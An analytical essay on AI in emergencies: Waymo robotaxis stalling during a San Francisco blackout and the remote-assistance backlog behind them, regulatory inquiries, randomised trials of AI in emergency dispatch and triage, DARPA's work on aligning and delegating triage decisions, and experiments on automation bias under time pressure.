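The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and the filing does not include what happened to the patient. At Grant Avenue, the first fire crew arrived within four minutes, and the car blocked a unit that came later.

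Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m., while handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on the hotline calls, mostly on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. California's 30-second limit for answering such calls took effect the following July.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Both figures are probably too low, especially the first, because staff were too busy to record everything. The effect of the cars is also hard to separate from that of the blackout, which would have caused traffic jams anyway. The fire department logged 801 calls in 24 hours and found that Waymo cars had hindered its response to three of them, or about 0.4%, though even one delay can be serious for a patient waiting for an ambulance.

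### Software or management

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. Companies generally program such cars to stop and request help in uncertain situations, and these cars did so. He blamed an "operational management failure" during the blackout, because Waymo could not handle so many requests at once. In his view, the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

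Waymo emphasised the size of the outage, which it described to the regulator as a novel challenge. Its staff told a city hearing in March 2026 that the power company's repair estimates had been too optimistic, and that Waymo had kept the service running so that passengers could finish their trips. Ending trips early could also have put passengers at risk by leaving them in stopped cars on dark streets.

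The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, after the city had sent several messages to avoid an area, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without getting an effective response. The company acted only after the mayor texted. Waymo therefore had six months' warning that officials might be unable to reach it during an emergency.

Suspending service earlier would have left fewer cars on the road by evening, but would not have cleared the streets at once. The city received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, probably because cars already out still had to park or return to their depots through dark junctions. Koopman's worst case is an earthquake that leaves thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. To prevent that, a company would need a way to park its whole fleet without staff advising each car. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco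 Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman and another safety researcher, Missy Cummings, want extra permit requirements for companies as their fleets grow.

The software's design is difficult to separate from its management. Waymo introduced the confirmation check as a safety measure during its early deployment, when a person might notice something the car had missed and waiting did little harm. In the blackout, hundreds of cars relied on the check. Many needed the same few people at once, as in the queue calculation, and a waiting car could block the junction for everyone else. The company now says it is adjusting the check to suit its current scale.

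*On Waymo's Traffic Jams* criticises the default action itself. A car with level 4 automation must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car may depend on a person to take over. If a Waymo car pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not, Smith says, it is arguably better described as level 3. This goes further than Koopman's criticism, because hiring more staff would shorten the pauses but not make them safe.

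### What companies disclose about remote assistance

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. If nobody replies to a truck's request, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, but a car in the middle of a city junction has no shoulder to pull onto.

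According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo told Markey in a letter that about half of the assistants work in the Philippines and that a car gets an answer within "a matter of seconds" on average. The cars resolve most of their questions before an assistant replies.

These figures make the backlog harder to explain. If the cars had made all 7,000 crossings in the four hours before the suspension and asked for confirmation every time, they would have sent about 29 requests a minute. If 70 assistants had taken 30 seconds over each request, they could have answered 140 a minute. Even if half of the crossings had fallen within a single hour, the requests would have filled less than half of the assistants' time in that hour.

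Something else must have used up the capacity. Many of the assistants may have been busy with cars in other cities, or lacked the training that Waymo requires for this type of request. Each answer may also have taken much longer than usual. Smith suggests that the blackout may also have disrupted the wireless link, the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have managed the queue badly. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff needed to free the car at the front first, even if another car's request came earlier. Hiring more assistants would help with some of these problems, but not with a disrupted wireless link.

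Only Waymo has the data to settle this, and it has released little. At a state hearing in January 2026, its representative cited trade secrets and refused to say how many cars had stalled or when, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later disclosed the total number of stops, but the city still can't tell how long each one lasted or whether it was near a fire station. At the March hearing, the company also declined to say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

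Other companies are no more open. All seven refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars often ask for help even when they could safely proceed without it. That is reasonable, but the number is one of the most important figures for emergency planning because it determines how many people the company needs when a whole district loses power.

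The senator's report focuses more on transmission delay than on the wait for a free assistant. Average transmission delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. A quarter of a second could matter for driving a car remotely, but it makes almost no difference to a car that has been waiting at a junction for ten minutes. The wait for an assistant matters far more, and no company reported how long it lasts during its busiest hours.

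Remote staff also have limited power to clear a street. Waymo's assistants can suggest a path, but the car may reject it. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at two miles per hour, but by February 2026 it had used it only in training. San Francisco's deputy fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a car, so first responders have to do it. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to ten miles per hour, which might clear a street faster but relies much more on the connection. When police activity trapped some Zoox robotaxis in Las Vegas, resolving the problem took about ten minutes even with remote help, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*.

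### Proceeding without an answer

Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Its lawyer Allison Drutchas explained at a federal safety forum that, in some places and at some times, the car should "trust its opinion and proceed, even if it hasn't gotten a response". The car would still treat the junction as a four-way stop and yield to other traffic.

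This changes the default action from waiting to going and gives the cars a form of pre-delegated authority for power cuts. The change would probably have prevented many of the December stops, and it would have left the assistants free to help cars with less common problems.

In return, Waymo gives up a second opinion when conditions are more dangerous than usual. At a dark junction, other drivers may not take turns, and a police officer may be directing traffic by hand. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes using a model that processes images and language to interpret an officer's signals, but adds that such models are too slow to control the car in real time. The car must also recognise when the new permission applies. If only one signal is dark in a district that still has power, a lorry may have hit the pole, in which case the extra caution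 is still useful.

Waymo reported no incidents in the 7,000 crossings, which is encouraging. But the true crash rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 2,300, which would mean about three crashes in a blackout of the same size. A person had also confirmed some of the crossings, so the record doesn't measure how well the cars would do alone.

How much safety the company loses depends on how often the assistants are right. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes a case where the assistant was wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered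 "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were still boarding. Nobody was hurt.

In this case the car's initial decision was right, and the human assistant's answer reversed it. Companies told Markey that their cars ignore dangerous advice, and his office cites this case as a reason to doubt that. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer to a factual question that it sent because its software was uncertain. Markey's report also criticises Waymo for using overseas assistants without US driving licences, but the assistant in this case was in Michigan.

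One error does not show that the assistants make the cars less safe, because Waymo does not publish how often they correct a mistake. If they catch ten errors for every one they introduce, the check is well worth keeping on ordinary days. A time limit would keep most of that benefit. For example, the car could wait 20 seconds for an answer and then cross if the junction was clear.

### The Fourth of July and the federal letter

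The next large failure, which had a different cause, came on 4 July 2026, when crowds gathered for fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The same jam caught the city's shuttle buses. ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026) mentions unplanned road closures as one cause of the congestion. Some of the cars ran out of battery power and had to be towed.

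NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports that another car, carrying a passenger, drove over fireworks in the street, apparently without slowing down. Nobody was injured. According to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), a car caught fire after driving over a lit firework.

The remedy for the blackout would have done little for the stranded cars. A car in a solid traffic jam cannot move, even if its software is programmed to act more decisively, and a car with a flat battery cannot follow directions given over the radio. Waymo could reduce this risk by sending cars back to their depots while they still have plenty of charge, or by keeping them away from large crowds. These accounts include no reports of a delayed ambulance or fire engine, so the evening is better evidence of poor planning for crowds than of harm to patients. Mayor Daniel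 Lurie nevertheless asked the state to require companies to prove they are ready for major events before deploying their cars.

Four days after the fireworks, NHTSA (2026) sent all developers of driverless cars its letter about a "clear pattern" of interference. The agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A company that accepts the agency's view can't excuse a failure by saying the situation was unusual.

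The letter does not give the number of incidents the agency had found, the companies involved, or the distance their cars had driven. It also doesn't mention remote assistance, although Markey (2026) had asked the agency in March to investigate it. The solutions that NHTSA asked developers to present in July do not appear to be public. Waymo responded publicly to the criticism in San Francisco by saying that it had successfully supported other large events, including World Cup matches, and would keep working with the city.

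NHTSA's next steps were mostly about deploying driverless cars faster. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that the agency announced new measures to do this on 30 July. The next day, the agency requested comments on guidance for exempting driverless vehicles from existing safety standards so that companies can use them commercially. It has also begun work on performance standards and new safety guidance, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the NHTSA press release that accompanied the letter. These could eventually set requirements for emergency scenes.

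The exemptions could make it harder for police to move a robotaxi that is blocking the way. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance had to find another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. Local officials said the delay did not significantly affect the response. An exemption can cover a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, which an officer could not have driven away.

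### Crash rates and missing rates

Waymo's crash record is much better than that of human drivers. In a letter to Markey, Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over its first 127 million driverless miles, compared with human drivers in the same areas. Its figure for San Francisco is 88%. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but they are based on crashes per mile and compared with a human benchmark. The records of interference with emergency crews include no rate per mile and no comparison with human drivers.

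A reduction that large could easily outweigh the harm from a few delayed ambulances. If human drivers would cause 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and robotaxis would cause 10, the robotaxis would have to delay a great many patients to cancel out that benefit. But a car can avoid collisions and still pull over for an ambulance, so the obstruction should be fixed even though the crash record is a good reason to keep robotaxis on the road.

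Crash rates per mile also mostly reflect ordinary days. A major earthquake might happen once in several decades, so it would barely change the average even if stalled robotaxis blocked half the city's fire engines. Human drivers get stuck in disasters too, but a fleet of robotaxis can stall together while waiting for the same control room to respond.

To judge how serious the interference is, a city needs to know how often robotaxis obstruct the emergency vehicles they meet. Nobody publishes that rate, and the available figures are consistent with anything from a nuisance to an alarming problem. San Francisco's fire department answers about 507 calls a day. If its 31 internal reports cover three years, that is one report for every 18,000 calls. But on most calls, crews probably don't meet a robotaxi. If they meet one on 1% of calls, there was one report for about every 180 encounters. If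 officers also report only a tenth of the obstructions, robotaxis obstructed crews in about one of every 18 encounters.

There is even less information about human drivers. They also block ambulances, through panic, loud music or bad parking, but fire officers rarely write reports about it. Austin has counted 230 problems with driverless cars since 2023, but the city keeps no similar list for human drivers, so the two can't be compared. The school bus case is a rare exception, because cameras on the bus recorded every vehicle. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, including the Waymo car. The other five were passenger vehicles that apparently had human drivers, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Someone who saw only the report about Waymo would not have learned either fact.

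Waymo could probably calculate its own rate, because its cars detect sirens and log their own position and movement. A fire department could provide a comparison with human drivers by fitting cameras to its engines for a few months and timing how long robotaxis and human-driven vehicles take to get out of the way.

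## Trials of AI in emergency calls and triage

Medical researchers can randomly assign emergency calls so that software advises staff on some and not on others, which gives them the comparison group that robotaxi records lack. Few teams have done this, and their results are mixed. A US military programme has studied triage choices on which experts disagree, and when people would let a machine make them.

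### Listening for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

A caller can start chest compressions only if somebody recognises the cardiac arrest, and this is often the dispatcher's job. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that monitored calls to Copenhagen's emergency line from September 2018 to the end of 2019. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. If the probability passed a threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board.

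The researchers randomised only the calls that the software flagged. Dispatchers saw the alert in about half of these calls, and the software recorded but hid it in the rest. After removing false alarms and some other calls, the researchers compared 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

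The software was better than the dispatchers at finding cardiac arrests, but it raised far more false alarms. The comparison below covers all 169,049 calls it processed.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly passed over | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Real cases made up only 0.7% of calls, so most alerts were false, as in the radar example. In the group that saw alerts, the software was about 20 seconds faster than the dispatchers.

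The problem here was the reverse of automation bias, as dispatchers discounted the tool's alerts. Dispatchers who know that four alerts in five are false have good reason to do so. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the tool did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers could not easily pick out the correct ones. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

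If dispatchers had followed every alert in the trial, they would have recognized 54 cardiac arrests that they missed. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each extra arrest, which would have raised the total number of such responses by only 2.7%. By the threshold formula for acting on an uncertain threat, following the alerts is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance needlessly. Many people would accept that trade when ambulances are free, but not when another patient is waiting for the same one.

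The alerts also had little room to improve recognition. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a rise of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible rise was 9.5 points. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 7. Dispatchers did much better on the flagged arrests than on arrests in general. The gap suggests that the software tended to miss the same difficult calls as the dispatchers, although the researchers' exclusions may account for some of it.

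A more basic problem was that the servers were too small for the work, and the software missed a quarter of all calls during the trial. A dispatch centre that relied on such a tool would need it most during a surge of calls, when an undersized server is most likely to fail.

### One ambulance and two patients in Sweden

In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) gave software the narrower task of helping dispatchers decide which waiting patient should get the next ambulance. They studied patients in two Swedish regions whom nurses had judged to need an ambulance but not lights and sirens. When an ambulance became free and at least two such patients were waiting, the dispatcher pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of these situations, the screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk and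 showed how confident the software was. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses and chose a patient.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst, or if the patients tied. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with the software and 62.5% without it, or one more correct choice for every 17 uses. The evidence is thin, because the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). The team also stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500, to fit the study into a doctoral thesis. And worse vital signs on arrival are only a proxy for how much a patient would gain from a faster ambulance.

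The task may explain why this advice had more effect than Copenhagen's. The free ambulance would go to one of the patients in any case, so a wrong suggestion didn't add a wasted journey. The Swedish dispatchers also requested the comparison when they had to choose between patients, while the Danish alert interrupted a conversation. Neither trial tested these explanations.

The design of the Swedish trial also limits what its result can show about replacing dispatchers. Before pressing the button, dispatchers had to exclude any situation in which the decision should depend on something other than medical risk, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. The trial therefore tested the software in situations where a dispatcher's local knowledge was least useful. Simulations before the trial had suggested that the software alone would be correct about 70% of the time, so removing the dispatcher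 would have brought very little benefit even in these selected cases.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, apparently the Danish and Swedish ones. The reviewers judged one to have a high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other. Eleven of the studies developed a model and checked it on past data, but none of those tested it on independent data from elsewhere. Only two of the 18 studies used large language models as their main system, so the published evidence is well behind the technology a dispatch centre could buy in 2026.

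### Emergency departments and ambulance crews

The largest reported benefit comes from an emergency department in Istanbul. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) randomised 18,000 adults to triage with AI support or to one of two standard systems. Compared with one of these, the Manchester Triage System, AI support cut the odds of dying in the department by 61% and lowered the complication rate from 10.3% to 4.4%.

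These figures come from a single-author study at one site and need confirmation from other hospitals. Triage mainly changes the order in which patients get treatment, and it is hard to see how a better order could prevent more than half of all deaths. The margin of error around the mortality figure also implies roughly 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in the two groups, or about 4%, which would be a very high rate for an emergency department.

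Other teams test models on old records. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested several language models on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. Such tests cover many real cases, but no nurse acts on the output and no patient's treatment changes. This matters because accurate software may not change what staff do. In the Copenhagen trial, the software was about as accurate on live calls as it had been on recordings, but it made no clear difference to what dispatchers did.

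Ambulance crews have had less contact with AI. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians, who saw possible benefits in triage, coordination and training but worried about legal exposure, unreliable equipment, software that ignores the context of a scene, and losing their professional discretion. The European Union has similar concerns, and its AI Act classes software that prioritises patients as high-risk.

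### Triage with no agreed right answer

Unlike a dispatcher's judgment about a cardiac arrest, many triage decisions cannot be checked against a registry. After a gunman attacked a Las Vegas concert in October 2017, one nearby hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds, and its small team had to decide whom to treat first. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to illustrate the decisions that the In the Moment programme addresses.

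DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced the programme in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). The programme's manager, Matt Turek, argued that the usual way of testing AI fails when experts disagree, because it relies on answers that people have agreed are correct. The programme instead measures how a particular trusted person tends to decide and builds an algorithm that decides the same way.

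Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published 62 written triage scenarios covering six decision-maker attributes, or tendencies in how people decide. The six are protocol focus (sticking to the rules even when that seems wasteful), utilitarianism (trying to save the most people), fairness, risk aversion, staying with current patients, and favouring patients who morally deserve it. Each scenario offers choices that reflect a high or low level of an attribute, and the language model receives a target level to match.

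The right triage decision depends on the target, as in this hypothetical case. A medic has 20 minutes before a helicopter arrives. Patient A is close to death and would need all 20 minutes of treatment, which would raise A's chance of survival from 5% to 30%. Patients B and C need ten minutes each, which would raise each one's chance from 40% to 90%. The unit's protocol is to treat the most severely injured living patient first.

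| | Treat A | Treat B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors | 1.1 | 1.85 |
| Score for protocol focus | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Score for saving the most lives | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how a DARPA contractor's algorithm makes such a choice. A language model scores every option on each attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the target. If the target is a protocol focus of 1, the algorithm picks treating A. If the target is 1 for saving lives, it picks treating B and C. If both targets are 1 and count equally, treating A misses them by 0.8 in total and treating B and C misses them by 1.0, so the algorithm picks A. If saving lives counts double, the totals become 1.6 and 1.1, and the algorithm picks B and C, even though the patients and their chances are the same.

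In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) tested a model on a scenario from the dataset in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. When given no target, the model chose to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse, but when given a target of high moral desert, it chose the other person.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, the best model made the intended choice in about 83% of cases when given a high target, 86% when given a low one, and about half when given none. These were small models from 2023, and current ones would probably do better. But Hu and colleagues had designed the options so that people could easily tell which attribute each one expressed, and only three of the 62 scenarios tested protocol focus. The scenarios also offer a fixed list of choices, while a real medic might radio for help or find a bystander who can press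 on a wound.

### The alignment score

To compare an algorithm with a person, researchers need a measure of how similarly the two decide. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, first asked people to make a series of triage choices. They turned the answers into a probability distribution showing how often the person leaned each way on an attribute, and did the same for the algorithm. They then compared the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

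JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Here P is the person's distribution, Q is the algorithm's, and M is the average of the two. KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all possible choices, where p and m are the probabilities that P and M give to each choice. The result is 0 if the person's and the algorithm's distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose a medic chooses to save the most lives in 80% of cases. An algorithm that does so in 20% of cases has a divergence of 0.28 from the medic, and one that always does so has a divergence of 0.11. The second algorithm is still imperfectly aligned because it never makes the exceptions the medic makes. But the score compares only how often each makes exceptions. An algorithm that also made exceptions in 20% of cases would have a divergence of 0, even if those cases were entirely different from the medic's.

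Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 answers per person for each scenario. They used far fewer, about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next, and relied on statistical smoothing to fill the gaps.

### Would professionals delegate?

DARPA planned to give the same scenarios to a human triage professional, an algorithm aligned to human attributes, and a baseline algorithm without information about those attributes. Other triage professionals would then see the decisions, without knowing who or what had made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as this willingness to delegate.

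In Cohn and colleagues' first full test, with 32 professionals including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses, alignment did not significantly predict trust. In their next study, it predicted both trust and willingness to delegate for one attribute, saving the most lives, but not for the other, patients' later quality of life. The researchers then rescored the same data with a new method and found the effect for both attributes. Rescoring data after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so trying the new method on new participants was a better test.

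In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. When they had to choose between an aligned algorithm and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Each one-unit rise in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of that preference by 2.75. Alignment was much less closely related to trust ratings. The correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

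The 85% figure measures a preference between two algorithms. Medics who would rather make every decision themselves still had to pick one, so the figure doesn't show how often medics would let an algorithm decide.

The effect does not depend on medical expertise. Smith and colleagues showed triage decisions to 263 civilians with no medical training. When a simulated decision-maker made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. People who cannot judge whether a treatment is sound may therefore trust a machine more because it agrees with them, so trust should be used cautiously as a measure of quality.

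### Agreement, law and benefit

A triage algorithm can agree with a trusted person and still make an unlawful choice. Two of the four attributes in McVay and colleagues' study are affiliation focus, the tendency to put one's own unit first, and merit focus, the tendency to favour patients who were not to blame for the situation. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for wounded soldiers. An algorithm that closely matched a medic with a strong affiliation focus could get an excellent alignment score while breaking the law by treating a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy.

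DARPA replies that triage has no agreed answer. Turek compares it to medical imaging, where radiologists disagree about the exact edge of an organ. Engineers in that field accept a computer's outline if it falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. Turek also argues that fixed values would not suit the military, because a commander's intent changes from one situation to the next. DARPA (2023) assigned the programme's legal and ethical advice to a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which were to bring in experts throughout the research.

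The imaging comparison supports the method of measurement better than it supports the choices being measured. Experts' outlines of an organ probably cluster around its real edge, but medics' preferences need not cluster around a lawful or fair decision, particularly if the medics share a bias. A commander could use the score to reject an algorithm that favours its own side, so measuring a bias does not endorse it. But advisers to a research project cannot check each decision in the field. A safer design would use a rule hierarchy, in which software first removes unlawful options and then uses the target attribute to choose among the rest.

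The score also omits competence, which the delegation models include alongside shared values. An algorithm could share a medic's values exactly and still misjudge how much blood a patient has lost. McVay and colleagues found that people's attribute profiles predicted the order in which they treated and evacuated casualties in virtual reality, so answers to the written questions are some guide to behaviour. But no result from the programme shows that delegating to an aligned algorithm saved a real patient.

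### Delegation without a human in the loop

DARPA had planned to use the second phase for mass-casualty events. According to Kitware, the phase that began in April 2025 instead extends the work to cybersecurity and aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation". Smith and colleagues argue that such systems are urgently needed where decisions must be made within seconds and human oversight would take too long. Decisions about which patient to treat first rarely have to be made that fast, so the argument applies better to a spreading cyberattack than to most triage.

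The phase also raises the target preference for aligned algorithms over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same figures as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, which would be a much larger achievement. DARPA's programme page, *In the Moment*, now describes the aim as aligning "super intelligence" with individual people.

*An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes a British project for a drone that would find wounded soldiers on the battlefield with thermal and visual cameras and collect their vital signs, to help a medic decide whom to treat first. The drone could shorten the search, which is dangerous for the medic, and leave the disputed triage decision to a person.

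## Laboratory experiments on people advised by machines under time pressure

Researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and vary the time limit to test whether a person with only seconds to check a machine adds any judgment. Hospitals and armies can rarely do this with staff at work.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

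In most rounds, participants answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In the other rounds, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI.

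The reported rates of rejecting good advice, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, are hard to interpret. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so we would expect about 524 easier rounds with an AI for the cadets and 1,560 for the public. The reported rates are based on 516 and 1,592 rounds. Kahn and colleagues therefore seem to have counted every easier round with an AI, including those in which the participant already had the right answer. If so, people rejected useful corrections less often than these rates suggest.

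Whether the adviser was labelled well tested or still in testing affected only the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with the first label and 4.6% with the second, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets harder to mislead, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets remained harder to mislead after adjustment for practice scores. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. General knowledge of AI did not predict who followed bad advice, which weakens the case that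 lessons about AI made the difference.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, on a task from their work, estimating the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. The experts assessed 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, assessed them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, a countdown limited them to 10 seconds per image for half the images. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

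One common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold could affect a patient's treatment. The researchers counted automation bias when an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side switched to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate there. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and was equally common with and without the countdown. The AI's advice corrected 29 wrong assessments, so it introduced slightly more errors of this kind than it removed. It still reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

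When the AI misled an expert, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Time pressure appeared to make these errors worse, but there were only 19 cases of each kind, and the errors varied so widely that the gap could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that hurried experts gave the AI more weight. Their average reliance, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to use the same 560 assessments, reports that average confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

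Some of the 38 cases behind the 7% figure may be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert may give a different estimate after a two-week break even without advice. A comparison group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how many.

### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people an AI's advice immediately with withholding it until they had answered. In the main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes on logic puzzles that involved choosing medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Half of the conditions included a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

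| | Poor advice followed | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timer | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| Advice first, timer | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, no timer | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
| Own answer first, timer | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |

Poor advice recommended a wrong or second-best medicine, and a second-best answer scored half a point. With the timer, people who saw the advice first answered faster and followed more poor advice, but their accuracy was similar.

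Whether people should see the advice before or after giving their own answer depends on the emergency. At these speeds, a hurried person who sees the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points for one who answers first. A nurse sorting a crowd of patients might therefore do more good with the advice shown first. A battery commander with one irreversible decision gains nothing from finishing early and has more reason to form an opinion before seeing the machine's advice.

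In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks of puzzles. Once they had worked with the timer, they kept hurrying without it. If military crews do the same, drills that reward only speed could teach them to hurry even when they have time to check. This is a risk for crews trained to react quickly, as Patriot crews were.

A newer experiment, reported in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), used a machine that was right much more often. The 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether both photos were of the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer with no time limit.

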